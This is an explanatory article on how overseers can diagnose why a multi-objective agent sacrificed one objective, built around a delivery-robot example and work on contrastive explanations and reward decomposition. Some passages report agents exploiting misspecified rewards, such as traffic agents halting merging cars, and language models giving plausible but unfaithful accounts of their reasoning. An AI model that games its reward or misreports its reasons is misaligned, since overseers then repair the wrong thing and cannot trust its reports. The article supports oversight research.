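# Explaining to an overseer why an agent sacrificed one objective for another

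## What it means for an agent to sacrifice an objective

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a robot that carries parcels, a controller that opens and shuts dam gates, or a language model that books travel. Each result an agent has to achieve or avoid is an objective, and most agents have several. Objectives often conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam controller that has to store water for farmers and also keep the lake from flooding. A fuller lake holds more water for the farmers but is more likely to flood. An agent sacrifices an objective when it takes an option that does worse on that objective than another available option, and gets more of something else in return.

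An agent usually has an overseer, the person responsible for it. The overseer can approve a decision, correct it or stop the agent, and so needs to know whether a sacrifice was right. The literature on explaining what agents do is large, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. However, *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes explanation methods for agents with conflicting objectives as scarce.

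### Policies, rewards and weights

Much of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a way of training agents by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on and not just the next one. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write it as

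R(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

where r is the reward at a given step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody knows the return in advance, so the agent works from a forecast. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Many agents simply pick the action with the highest Q-value.

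When an agent has several objectives, its reward and its forecast each become a list with one number per objective. These lists are harder to rank than single numbers. For example, if one policy is expected to give a faster trip and another a safer one, neither list is better on both objectives. The comparison is still easy when one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if nothing dominates it, so any available alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another.

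Choosing among Pareto-optimal options takes extra information, usually a set of weights. A weight is how much one unit of an objective counts in the agent's total score. The agent multiplies each forecast by its weight and adds up the results. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which option scores highest. The units used for each objective also affect the score. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) observe in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that moral objectives typically lack a common scale, which makes any combined score sensitive to how each one is measured.

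### A delivery robot with two routes

In this invented example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across an office building and can take route A or route B. The setting is adapted from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), in which a robot had to balance travel time against collisions and intrusiveness, but the figures below are fictitious.

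| | Weight per unit | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected collisions | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Intrusions on people | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Battery units | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total cost** | | **17** | **23** |

An expected collision figure of 0.1 means one collision in ten trips, on average. Everything in the table is a cost, so lower is better. Route A costs 10 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 17 and route B costs 5 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 23. A cost is a negative reward, so the routes' Q-values are −17 and −23, ignoring discounting. The robot takes route A, giving up five minutes and one unit of battery to avoid 0.4 expected collisions and two intrusions. Under the robot's own cost function, the extra time and battery use add 6 to the total, while avoiding the collisions and intrusions reduces it by 12.

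Both routes are Pareto-optimal because B is better on time and battery, while A is better on the other two objectives. A route that took 12 minutes but otherwise matched A would not be Pareto-optimal, since A is faster and no worse on anything else. No overseer who cared only about these four objectives could prefer it to A.

A weighted sum cannot select every Pareto-optimal option, though. If we count only minutes and collisions and add a compromise route of 8 minutes and 0.35 collisions, no other route dominates it. But with minutes weighted at 1, the compromise has a lower weighted sum than A only if a collision weighs under 8, and a lower one than B only if a collision weighs over 20. No weight satisfies both conditions. Hayes and colleagues call the set of policies that some choice of weights selects the convex hull. A weighted sum cannot express an overseer's preference for the compromise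 route. It also cannot express a strict limit, such as ruling out any route above 0.3 collisions however much time it saves.

### Four causes of the same sacrifice

Suppose the overseer sees the parcel arrive by route A, five minutes later than it could have. The overseer cannot tell from this behaviour alone whether something is wrong with the robot, because at least four different causes would produce the same behaviour.

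A sacrifice may not mean that anything is wrong with the robot. Neither route is best on every objective, so any robot, however well built, must sacrifice something. If the overseer agrees with the weights and the forecasts, A is the right choice and the robot needs no repair. The building could still be improved, since clearing the boxes out of the corridor on route B would lower that route's collision figure. The planner that Sukkerd and colleagues designed checks for such conflicts between objectives before it explains anything. If an objective conflicts with no other, the explanation just states that the objective's value is already the best possible.

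A sacrifice can also result from the wrong weights. Suppose the robot is light and padded, and its overseer would give a collision a weight of only 3. A then costs 15.3 and B costs 14.5, so the robot should have taken B. This is misprioritisation, a sacrifice made because the agent weighs its objectives differently from the way the overseer wants. The remedy is to change the weights and have the robot plan again. A difference in weights doesn't always change the best route. If a collision has weight w, A costs 15 + 0.1w and B costs 13 + 0.5w, so the two are equal at w = 5 and A is better above that. An overseer whose weight is 6 would still want A, the route the robot chose with a weight of 20.

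Real systems show both harmless and harmful errors of this kind. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the word "misweighting" for a score that covers the right concerns but gets their relative importance wrong. In the paper's traffic simulation, too small a penalty on lane changes lowered performance by the true measure, while too small a penalty on acceleration did not. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, one of them written for a racing game, and found more serious errors. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a driving policy would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate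 for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers.

Weights end up like this because engineers have to set them before seeing the actual alternatives. Roijers and colleagues note that people find it harder to put a number on a hypothetical tradeoff than to choose between actual alternatives. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used some form of trial and error.

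A third possibility is that the weights are right but the forecast is wrong. Suppose the robot's map is old, and route B has 0.15 expected collisions instead of the predicted 0.5. Then B's true total is 5 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 16, one less than A's. (Any true collision figure under 0.2 would make B the better route.) The overseer and the robot agree about what matters, but the robot still sacrifices five minutes for nothing. It needs a new map or more experience. Hayes and colleagues give a household example in which a robot smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner might object that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which is a complaint about its forecast. Or the owner might accept the estimate and object that so small a risk was worth taking to save the vase, which is a complaint about its weights.

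A small experiment by Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows how alike bad forecasts and a bad objective can look. A simulated agent moves on a five-by-five grid, earning 10 points for reaching a goal eight steps away and normally losing 10 for entering a pit, which ends the attempt. When Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5, the agent learned to head for a pit in all ten training runs. The goal was still the better choice, worth 6.38 from the starting square against about 4.0 for the pit, but the agent had ended so many attempts in the nearby pit that it rarely got the chance to learn the goal's value. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to +20, the agent again chose the pit in all ten runs, this time correctly, because the pit was now the best destination under the reward as written. The first agent had bad forecasts, and the second had good forecasts but a bad objective. Jueng admits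 misreading the +5 case at first, and separated the two only by computing the best possible policy under each reward and comparing it with the learned one. That comparison is quick on a 25-square grid but seldom practical for an agent in a real building.

Finally, the score may leave out something the overseer cares about. In the invented example, suppose route A also ties up the building's only lift, which the overseer would count as a penalty of 8. A's total penalty is then 25, against 23 for B. Even if the robot's four weights and four forecasts are all exactly right, its score has no entry for the lift. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward includes progress but not passenger experience, so it may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

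An agent has an incentive to sacrifice any objective its score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for a world with limited resources, where the agent's score includes only some of the attributes a person values. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, which would improve its score, so the state would not be final. The theorem describes an agent that can change the world freely, unlike a robot choosing between two fixed routes, but it explains why a missing objective tends to be the one that suffers.

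A missing objective is arithmetically the same as one with a weight of zero, but it needs a different repair from a wrong weight, because nobody can raise the weight on a quantity that nobody has defined or measured. In Shi and Knox's design procedure, the designer lists the objectives, then finds something measurable to stand for each (peak acceleration for collisions, for instance), and only then fits the weights, by asking which of two imagined outcomes a person would rather have. A designer who left out an objective therefore has to return to the first step, rather than only redo the last one as for a wrong weight.

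The middle step can also fail, and the result looks like an omission. In another of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the score used average speed instead of average commute time. Larger models learned to stop cars on the slip road and never let them merge, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck.

Repairing the wrong part can be worse than leaving the robot alone. Suppose the fault is the old map, but the overseer blames the weights and cuts the collision weight to 3. The robot switches to route B, but it will now also accept 0.5 expected collisions to save five minutes in places where 0.5 is the true figure. Or suppose the fault is the missing lift, but the overseer raises the weight on minutes to just above 2.2, at which point the robot picks B. The robot will then hurry everywhere, whether or not there is a lift.

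### What a useful answer has to contain

An explanation is useful if it lets the overseer tell these four causes apart. A total alone is not enough, because "Route B would have scored 6 worse" accurately reports the robot's calculation under all four. To spot misprioritisation, the overseer needs the weights and a separate forecast for each objective, which is the idea behind reward decomposition. Detecting a bad forecast requires an outside check, such as the collision record for route B. No breakdown of the score includes the lift, but it can at least list what the score covers, so that the overseer has a chance to notice the gap.

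A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of findings from philosophy and psychology, treats people's explanations as usually contrastive. It adopts Peter Lipton's terms: the fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that did not. What counts as an answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Likewise, the collision figures explain why the robot took A rather than B, but not why it took A rather than staying in its dock. Sukkerd and colleagues build their explanations on this pattern. Their robot names an alternative that is five minutes shorter, adds that it would bring 0.4 more expected collisions, and concludes that the time saved is not worth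 the extra collisions.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have differed if the action, the situation or the weights had been different. For example, the robot would have taken B if a collision had weighed less than 5, or if it had expected fewer than 0.2 collisions there. With only two options, counterfactual and contrastive explanations coincide, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes, because any change that makes the robot reject A makes it choose B. With twenty routes they can differ, because the smallest change that makes the robot reject A may lead it to a route the overseer never had in mind.

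Either form can misrepresent how the agent decided. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects how the system reached its decision, from a plausible one, which convinces people. Suppose the robot reports that it took route A to avoid disturbing anyone. This sounds considerate, and A does disturb fewer people. But if intrusions are removed from the score, A still scores lower, and so better, at 15 against 17. If collisions are removed instead, B scores lower, at 13 against 15, so collisions decided the choice. The report is still partly right, since intrusions supplied 4 of the 12 points in A's favour. Cases like this are a good reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do.

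They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need one. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights sensible words when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible highlights and would decide well, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to the next.

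The problem is sharpest for language models, which can produce reasons in fluent prose. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a model's written reasoning may give a valid path to the answer other than the one its computation took, and may omit factors that affected the result. This can lead an overseer to repair the wrong thing. If a delivery robot attributed its delay to concern for people when the cause was an old map that predicted collisions that never happen, its overseer would adjust the weight on intrusions and leave the map uncorrected.

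## Comparing the chosen plan with a rejected one

One way to explain a sacrifice is to compare the agent's plan with one it rejected and state what the agent gained and lost by its choice. This comparison suits the way people ask for reasons, but how useful it is to an overseer depends heavily on which rejected plan it uses.

### Why people ask for a comparison

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton argues that an answer to "why this rather than that?" should cite a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the case it is being compared with. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not.

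Lipton doesn't say what to do when there are several differences, especially when they work against each other, as they do in every tradeoff. Route B differs from route A in four ways, two in its favour and two against, so an explanation of the delivery robot's choice has to weigh the differences as well as name them. It also has to leave some out. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, people seldom expect a complete list of causes; they pick out one or two, and cognitive biases affect which ones.

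In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) studied how people select reasons by interviewing twelve computer operators at an IBM research centre. Klein asked about a large file that was waiting for a broken printer while the print queue filled up. The operators could copy the file to tape, print it elsewhere, call its owner, wait, or install a new printer. Klein asked them to rank these options and justify the ranking pair by pair. They mostly named the objectives on which the two options differed. When Klein asked why waiting was better than installing a printer, one operator laughed and answered "cost!" The same operator said copying to tape was better than waiting because it was faster.

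Klein proposed a program that would imitate this habit for any choice based on a weighted sum. For each objective, the program computes how many points the difference between two options adds to or subtracts from the chosen option's lead. It then collects the points in favour, largest first, and stops as soon as they outweigh all the points against. Compared with route B, route A gains 8 points for collisions and 4 for intrusions, and loses 5 for minutes and 1 for battery. The 8 points for collisions outweigh the total of 6 against A, so the program would explain the choice by collisions and leave out intrusions. If the user asked "why not B?", it would also give the main point against A, the five extra minutes.

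One purpose was to find faults in the weights. Klein developed the approach further in *A Framework for Explaining Decision-Theoretic Advice* (1994), written with Shortliffe, and in the book *Decision-Analytic Intelligent Systems* (2013). The book describes a working program that recommends an option and justifies it. A user who finds the justification unconvincing can correct the part that looks wrong and ask again.

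The outcomes of the options in that book are certain. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) explains the choices of agents that act over many steps without knowing how each step will turn out. Its program forecasts how often each rewarded outcome will occur and multiplies that frequency by the outcome's reward. It then shows the user the smallest set of these products needed to prove that the recommended action is best, even if every outcome left out earned the lowest possible reward. When the program recommended university courses, one or two products were enough in all 182 cases.

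This explains a recommendation without comparing it to an alternative, but the 37 computer science students who tried the program kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. Khan and colleagues therefore extended the program to show the same figures for the student's own choice. The students had at first disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanations changed their minds about 9. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned objectives the program did not model, such as matching a student's interests, so no explanation of its reasoning could have settled them.

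### Finding a plan to compare with

Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole plans, and their planner searches for the foils itself. The designer first ties each objective to things that people in the building would recognise. Travel time depends on the length of a stretch of corridor, collisions depend on its density of obstacles and the robot's speed, and intrusiveness depends on whether a location is public, semi-private or private.

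The robot reports each objective according to how people measure it. Collisions are events, so it gives an expected number. Travel time has a standard unit, so it uses that unit. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, and readers couldn't interpret a sum of penalty points, so the robot gives the number of places where it predicts it will be somewhat or very intrusive.

After finding its best plan, the planner looks for a plan that does better on each objective in turn. To find a faster alternative to route A, for example, it sets an upper bound on travel time below A's ten minutes, reduces the weight on travel time to a small number, keeps the other weights the same, and plans again. Among the plans that meet the time bound, the result has the lowest weighted total on the other objectives. It is also Pareto-optimal, because any plan that dominated it would also meet the bound and have a lower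 total, so the planner would have returned that plan.

Planning again means solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The main variables are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The program finds the values with the lowest total cost that satisfy these constraints:

- The robot leaves each state as often as it enters it. The exceptions are the start, which it leaves once more than it enters, and the goal, where it arrives once.
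- The robot uses at most one action in each state. Each action has a variable that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and at most one per state can be on.
- The expected total for the objective in question stays within its bound.

Without the on-off variables, the planner could return a plan that chooses between routes at random. It might, for instance, bring the average trip down to eight minutes by sending the robot along route B on 40% of trips and along route A on the rest. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out such plans because they are harder to describe and because the robot makes each trip only once. A bound also lets the planner find foils that no set of weights would select, such as the compromise route described earlier.

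The robot then fills in a fixed pattern with the gain, the loss and a verdict. For route B, the result would be:

> I could save 5 minutes and 1 unit of battery by taking route B instead, but this would add 0.4 expected collisions and 2 intrusions. I rejected route B because the savings are not worth the extra collisions and intrusions.

The figures are the ones the planner used, so this part of the explanation is faithful. The verdict is less faithful because it suggests that the robot considered B and rejected it, when the planner looked for B only after choosing A, to have something to compare it with. The verdict also treats collisions and intrusions alike, although the robot would have chosen A even if intrusions had been given no weight.

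The pattern also doesn't give the cause of the difference in collisions, such as the boxes in B's corridor. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* concludes from the psychological research that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Klein's program would have added a short canned reason, for instance that cheap printing takes longer because it uses a slow printer. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, by Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, offers a general framework for explaining an agent's behaviour by its causes. A cause is also easy for an overseer to check, since someone can go and see whether the boxes are still there.

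### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the overseer knows the robot's weights on minutes, intrusions and battery, and wants to infer its collision weight, w, from its choice. As calculated earlier, A and B tie when w is 5. In general, the break-even weight is the choice's net weighted loss on all the other objectives, divided by the units gained on the objective in question. Here that is 2 divided by 0.4.

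Choosing A over B therefore shows only that the robot's collision weight exceeds 5. The actual weight is 20, but a robot with a weight of 6 or 600 would make the same choice and give the same explanation, since the pattern contains no weights. An overseer whose weight is 10 agrees with the choice, because A then costs 16 and B costs 18, so this overseer cannot tell that the robot weighs collisions twice as heavily as it should. An overseer whose weight is 3 would have preferred B and can tell from this one comparison that something is wrong.

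The overseer learns even less without knowing the other weights. A robot that gave collisions almost no weight would also choose A if it gave an intrusion a weight above 3. Its explanation would be identical, including the part about collisions.

Comparing the chosen plan with more rejected plans narrows the range. Suppose the building also has route C, which is slow and very safe, and route D, which is moderately fast.

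| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Intrusions | Battery units | Robot's total (w = 20) | Overseer's total (w = 10) | What choosing A over it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 16 | |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 18 | w is above 5 |
| C | 12 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 17.4 | 17.2 | w is below 25 |
| D | 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 15 | w is above 15 |

By choosing A over D, the robot spends three more minutes to avoid 0.2 collisions, which makes sense only if a collision weighs more than 15 minutes. By choosing A over C, it declines to spend another two minutes to avoid a further 0.08 collisions, so a collision must weigh less than 25 minutes. Because C and D match A on intrusions and battery, these limits hold whatever weights the robot gives those two objectives. An overseer who weighs a collision at 10 minutes would have wanted the robot to take D, and now has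 evidence of misprioritisation.

Without doing this algebra, the overseer can read that the robot spent three minutes to avoid 0.2 expected collisions and consider whether that was worth it.

### How the foil can flatter the agent

The overseer whose weight is 10 approves of route A after seeing only B, but objects after seeing D. Whoever picks the foil can therefore influence the verdict without stating anything false. Requiring foils to be Pareto-optimal prevents the crudest version of this, in which the robot compares its plan with one that is worse in every way. The requirement still allows B, which is the best route for time and battery.

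In the method of Sukkerd and colleagues, the foil depends on how large an improvement the designer asks for. If the time bound is 9 minutes, the planner returns D, which has a penalty of 11 on the other objectives, compared with 18 for B. If the bound is 6 minutes, D is too slow and the planner returns B. If the designer asks for only a tiny improvement, the planner may return a route that is a few seconds faster and otherwise almost the same, and the overseer would learn little about the tradeoff from it.

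Sukkerd and colleagues therefore make the bound soft. The designer sets a target, and the planner may miss it but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the miss. A hard limit still keeps the foil from doing worse on the objective than the chosen plan. With a soft target of 6 minutes, D misses by one minute and B meets the target. If we ignore the small weight left on minutes, the planner returns B when the penalty is above 7 per minute and D when it is between about 1.3 and 7. Below about 1.3, it returns route A itself, which is not a foil. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest penalties that rise more steeply for larger misses, but leave the choice of target and penalty to future work.

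Klein proposes a rule that is harder to abuse. When a user asks why an option is best, the program compares it with the two options that have the closest scores. For the delivery robot these are C and D, which are also the most informative foils for checking its collision weight. Close scores help because the distance between the robot's weight and a foil's break-even weight is the gap between the two totals divided by the difference in collisions. For D this is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, and for B it is 6 divided by 0.4, or 15. The best foil for exposing a wrong collision weight therefore has a total close to the chosen plan's and a clearly different collision figure.

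Even a fair rule relies on the robot's weights and forecasts. The planner searches for foils using the robot's weights on the other objectives, so the faster route it finds may not be the one the overseer would prefer. If the map is old and shows boxes in a corridor that someone has since cleared, every foil that uses that corridor looks worse than it is. The comparison also leaves out any objective that the score omits, such as the lift.

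### Letting the overseer name the foil

An overseer who has an alternative in mind can ask why the agent didn't choose it. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes a planner, then still in development, that turns the question "why not B?" into a constraint, plans again under that constraint, and reports the consequences. The request can also describe a behavior, such as waiting until somebody moves an obstacle. The overseer can refine the question by adding constraints, and if no plan satisfies a request, the planner looks for the closest one.

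This lets the overseer choose the foil instead of the designer, but the overseer has to know what to ask for. An overseer who has never heard of route D will not ask why the robot did not take it. With a looser request, such as one for any route under nine minutes, the overseer would find D without naming it.

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a planner that divides something among several people. Its method, CMAOE, works on any problem of this kind that can be written as a mixed-integer program. In the main example, several people share a storage depot with limited space, and Alice asks why the plan leaves out her bed. CMAOE adds the constraint that the depot must contain her bed and solves the problem again. If the only change is that Alice's bed, worth 2 to her, replaces Bob's,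 worth 4 to him, the explanation for Alice is that including her bed would lower the total value by 2. A short version gives only that loss, while a full version lists each change and whom it affects.

Forcing one change can cause many others, and a long list of changes is hard to read. CMAOE therefore searches for a new plan that scores well and differs little from the original. A designer can prioritize either aim. Prioritizing few changes makes the explanation shorter, but the new plan tends to score slightly worse. This can make the user's request seem to lower the score more than it has to, because a better plan that includes the bed may exist. Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on 100 questions in each of four types of problem. Both settings gave the same score and number of changes for 67 of the depot questions but only 9 of the questions about vehicle routes.

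In the first of two user studies, 207 computer science students saw allocations that were deliberately bad for them. In the depot problem, those who then read a full comparison rated their desire to complain at 2.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who read only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The second study, with 40 participants, tested CMAOE against counterfactual explanations, which described how a person's own inputs would have had to differ for them to get what they wanted. CMAOE's comparisons reduced the desire to complain more than the counterfactual explanations did in the depot problem, but there was no significant difference in a problem about seating wedding guests.

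Fewer complaints may not benefit an overseer. The planner's solutions were optimal for its own objective, and neither study included an allocation with the wrong weights for participants to catch. The results show that comparisons make people more willing to accept an unwelcome decision, which is useful if the decision is right but harmful if it is wrong.

### Whether a complete explanation works better

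Comparisons aren't necessarily the most helpful explanations, even though people ask for them. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested comparisons against complete explanations in a maze. Participants first memorised the policy of an imaginary player called Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10, otherwise moves down, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, to predict a different agent's next move. Every branch of the complete tree ended in a move, while some branches of the contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice".

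The experiment varied the size of both trees. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones nine or ten. Participants answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was the smaller one. When both were small, speed did not differ significantly, but participants rated the complete tree as easier. Even when the contrastive tree was the smaller one, neither speed nor perceived difficulty differed significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. Narayanan and colleagues analyzed only the 51 of 87 recruits who passed the practice questions, so the results may not hold for people who find such charts difficult.

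The study has limited bearing on tradeoffs. Predicting a move is a different task from judging a sacrifice, and "same as Alice" describes what the agent does but not what it gained or lost. Participants also had to keep Alice's policy in mind, which Narayanan and colleagues suggest may have slowed them down. The robot's explanation, by contrast, gives the reader the relevant figures for the foil. In Sukkerd and colleagues' user study, such explanations helped people judge whether a plan suited a given set of priorities.

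Narayanan and colleagues expect comparisons to do better once complete explanations grow too large to follow, and a complete account of a planner's options would be far larger than ten endpoints. A building with 30 junctions and three exits from each has 3³⁰ possible policies, or about 200 trillion. Nobody can read that many, so somebody has to select a few.

The objection is stronger when there are only a few options. The table of four routes above fully explains the robot's choice and gives an overseer more information than any single comparison with B. A list of the robot's four weights is shorter still, and an overseer whose own collision weight is 10 would immediately notice that the robot's is 20. But weights alone do not show whether a disagreement affects any actual decision, and, as Roijers and colleagues point out, people find hypothetical tradeoffs harder to judge than real alternatives.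 An overseer is therefore better off with the weights and a few close foils than with either alone.

People's stated preferences also point towards fuller explanations. In a small study reported in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants preferred example explanations that covered the agent's whole policy and gave ample information. They may have preferred explanations of the policy partly because the best single action in the example was usually obvious. In the first study by Zehtabi and colleagues, participants were significantly more satisfied with the full comparison than with the short one for two of the four problem types, wedding seating and vehicle routes.

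An agent can find rejected plans to compare with its choice by planning again only if it has explicit weights for its objectives and a model of its surroundings. An agent that learned by trial and error may have no such model, and its designers may have combined its objectives into a single reward before training. To compare its options on each objective, the designers must keep the rewards separate while it learns.

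## Splitting an agent's expected reward into its parts

In reward decomposition, an agent learns a separate forecast of future reward for each objective, with no need for a map or a planner. The delivery robot's Q-value for route A is −17, which doesn't reveal how many collisions the robot expects. A decomposed forecast gives −10 for minutes, −2 for collisions, −2 for intrusions and −3 for battery. In general, the parts add up to the total:

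Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and each term on the right is the expected return from one objective, multiplied by that objective's weight. The equation holds because the reward at each step is the sum of its parts, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. However, every term must be calculated for the same behaviour after action a. If the time term is calculated for a robot that turns left at the next corner and the collision term for one that turns right, their sum doesn't describe any trip the robot could make.

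Researchers first split rewards to build better agents, rather than to explain agents' choices. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from several simpler learners, each with its own reward, and a central program that picked the action with the highest total expected reward. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate reward for every pellet, fruit and ghost. Their agent scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player, but it learned close to 1,800 forecasts, far more than an overseer could read.

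*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to explanation, using a game whose reward combines points for fruit with a penalty for lightning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) defined two forms of explanation. Saulières reports that several later works combine these with other methods.

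### The full difference and the short one

The reward difference explanation subtracts the foil's forecast from the chosen action's forecast, one objective at a time.

| | Minutes | Collisions | Intrusions | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (chosen) | −10 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −17 |
| Route B (foil) | −5 | −10 | −6 | −2 | −23 |
| **A minus B** | **−5** | **+8** | **+4** | **−1** | **+6** |

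The overseer usually sees the bottom row as a bar chart. User studies, including *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), have tested how well non-experts understand such charts.

Each bar is a weight multiplied by a forecast. The +8 for collisions comes from 0.4 fewer collisions at 20 points each, but 0.1 fewer collisions at 80 points each would produce the same bar. An overseer who wants to check the robot's priorities therefore needs to see the two figures separately. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns unweighted forecasts and applies the weights afterwards. An overseer can then try other weights without retraining the agent. With a collision weight of 10, for instance, A's lead over B shrinks from 6 to 2. This test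 is less reliable when the agent still has many choices to make, because the forecasts assume it will make them under its old weights.

A full chart becomes hard to read with ten or twenty objectives, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two lists. The first contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Klein's program built the same list, and for route A it again contains only collisions, because that 8-point advantage exceeds the total loss of 6 points.

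The second list contains the disadvantages that made every advantage on the first list necessary. The program adds up all the advantages on the first list except the smallest, then finds the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds that sum. Route A has only one listed advantage, so the sum is zero and any single disadvantage exceeds it. Under the definition, the program picks the largest, which is minutes. The short explanation is then that Route A's 8-point advantage on collisions outweighed its 5-point disadvantage on minutes.

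The second list is more informative when the choice is closer. If a collision weighed 10, collisions and intrusions would each give A an advantage of 4. Neither alone exceeds the loss of 6, so the program would list both. If one is left out, the remaining 4 points are fewer than the 5 for minutes. The overseer learns that avoiding collisions would not have justified even the extra minutes without fewer intrusions as well.

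The short form of the original comparison leaves out intrusions and battery, which can mislead an overseer. It leaves the overseer unable to tell how much weight the robot puts on intrusions, which could be anything from 0 to just under 4 without changing the explanation. It also understates the chosen route's lead, which is 6 points rather than the 3 suggested by comparing 8 with 5. Suppose the overseer suspects that the robot's map exaggerates the collisions on route B. A lead of 3 would disappear if B's true figure were 0.35 collisions instead of 0.5, but the actual lead disappears only at 0.2. The full table covers only four objectives, so it is short enough that the overseer should be given it.

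### A large forecast may decide nothing

Suppose the robot also earns 100 points for delivering the parcel, whichever route it takes. The delivery reward would then be by far the largest part of both forecasts, but it would be the same in each, so it would not affect the choice of route. An explanation based only on the largest part would wrongly attribute the choice to the delivery reward.

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses such an explanation for a simulated robot arm that picks up coloured cubes. When a user asks why the robot chose an object, the answer names the part of the reward with the highest forecast as the main contributor. When the user asks why it chose that object over another, the answer uses reward differences, which avoid the problem.

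MacGlashan and colleagues measure a part's influence by removing it and seeing how much the agent's choice changes. By this measure, only collisions influence the delivery robot's choice of route A. But the measure can miss reasons when either is enough without the other. If an intrusion weighed 3.5, avoiding intrusions would be worth 7 points and avoiding collisions 8. Either would outweigh the loss of 6, so removing only one wouldn't change the choice, and both would appear to have no influence. Removing both would switch the robot to B.

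Reward weights are a poor guide to what an agent will pursue. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a Pacman agent that earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. An overseer who saw only these point values would have expected it to chase ghosts.

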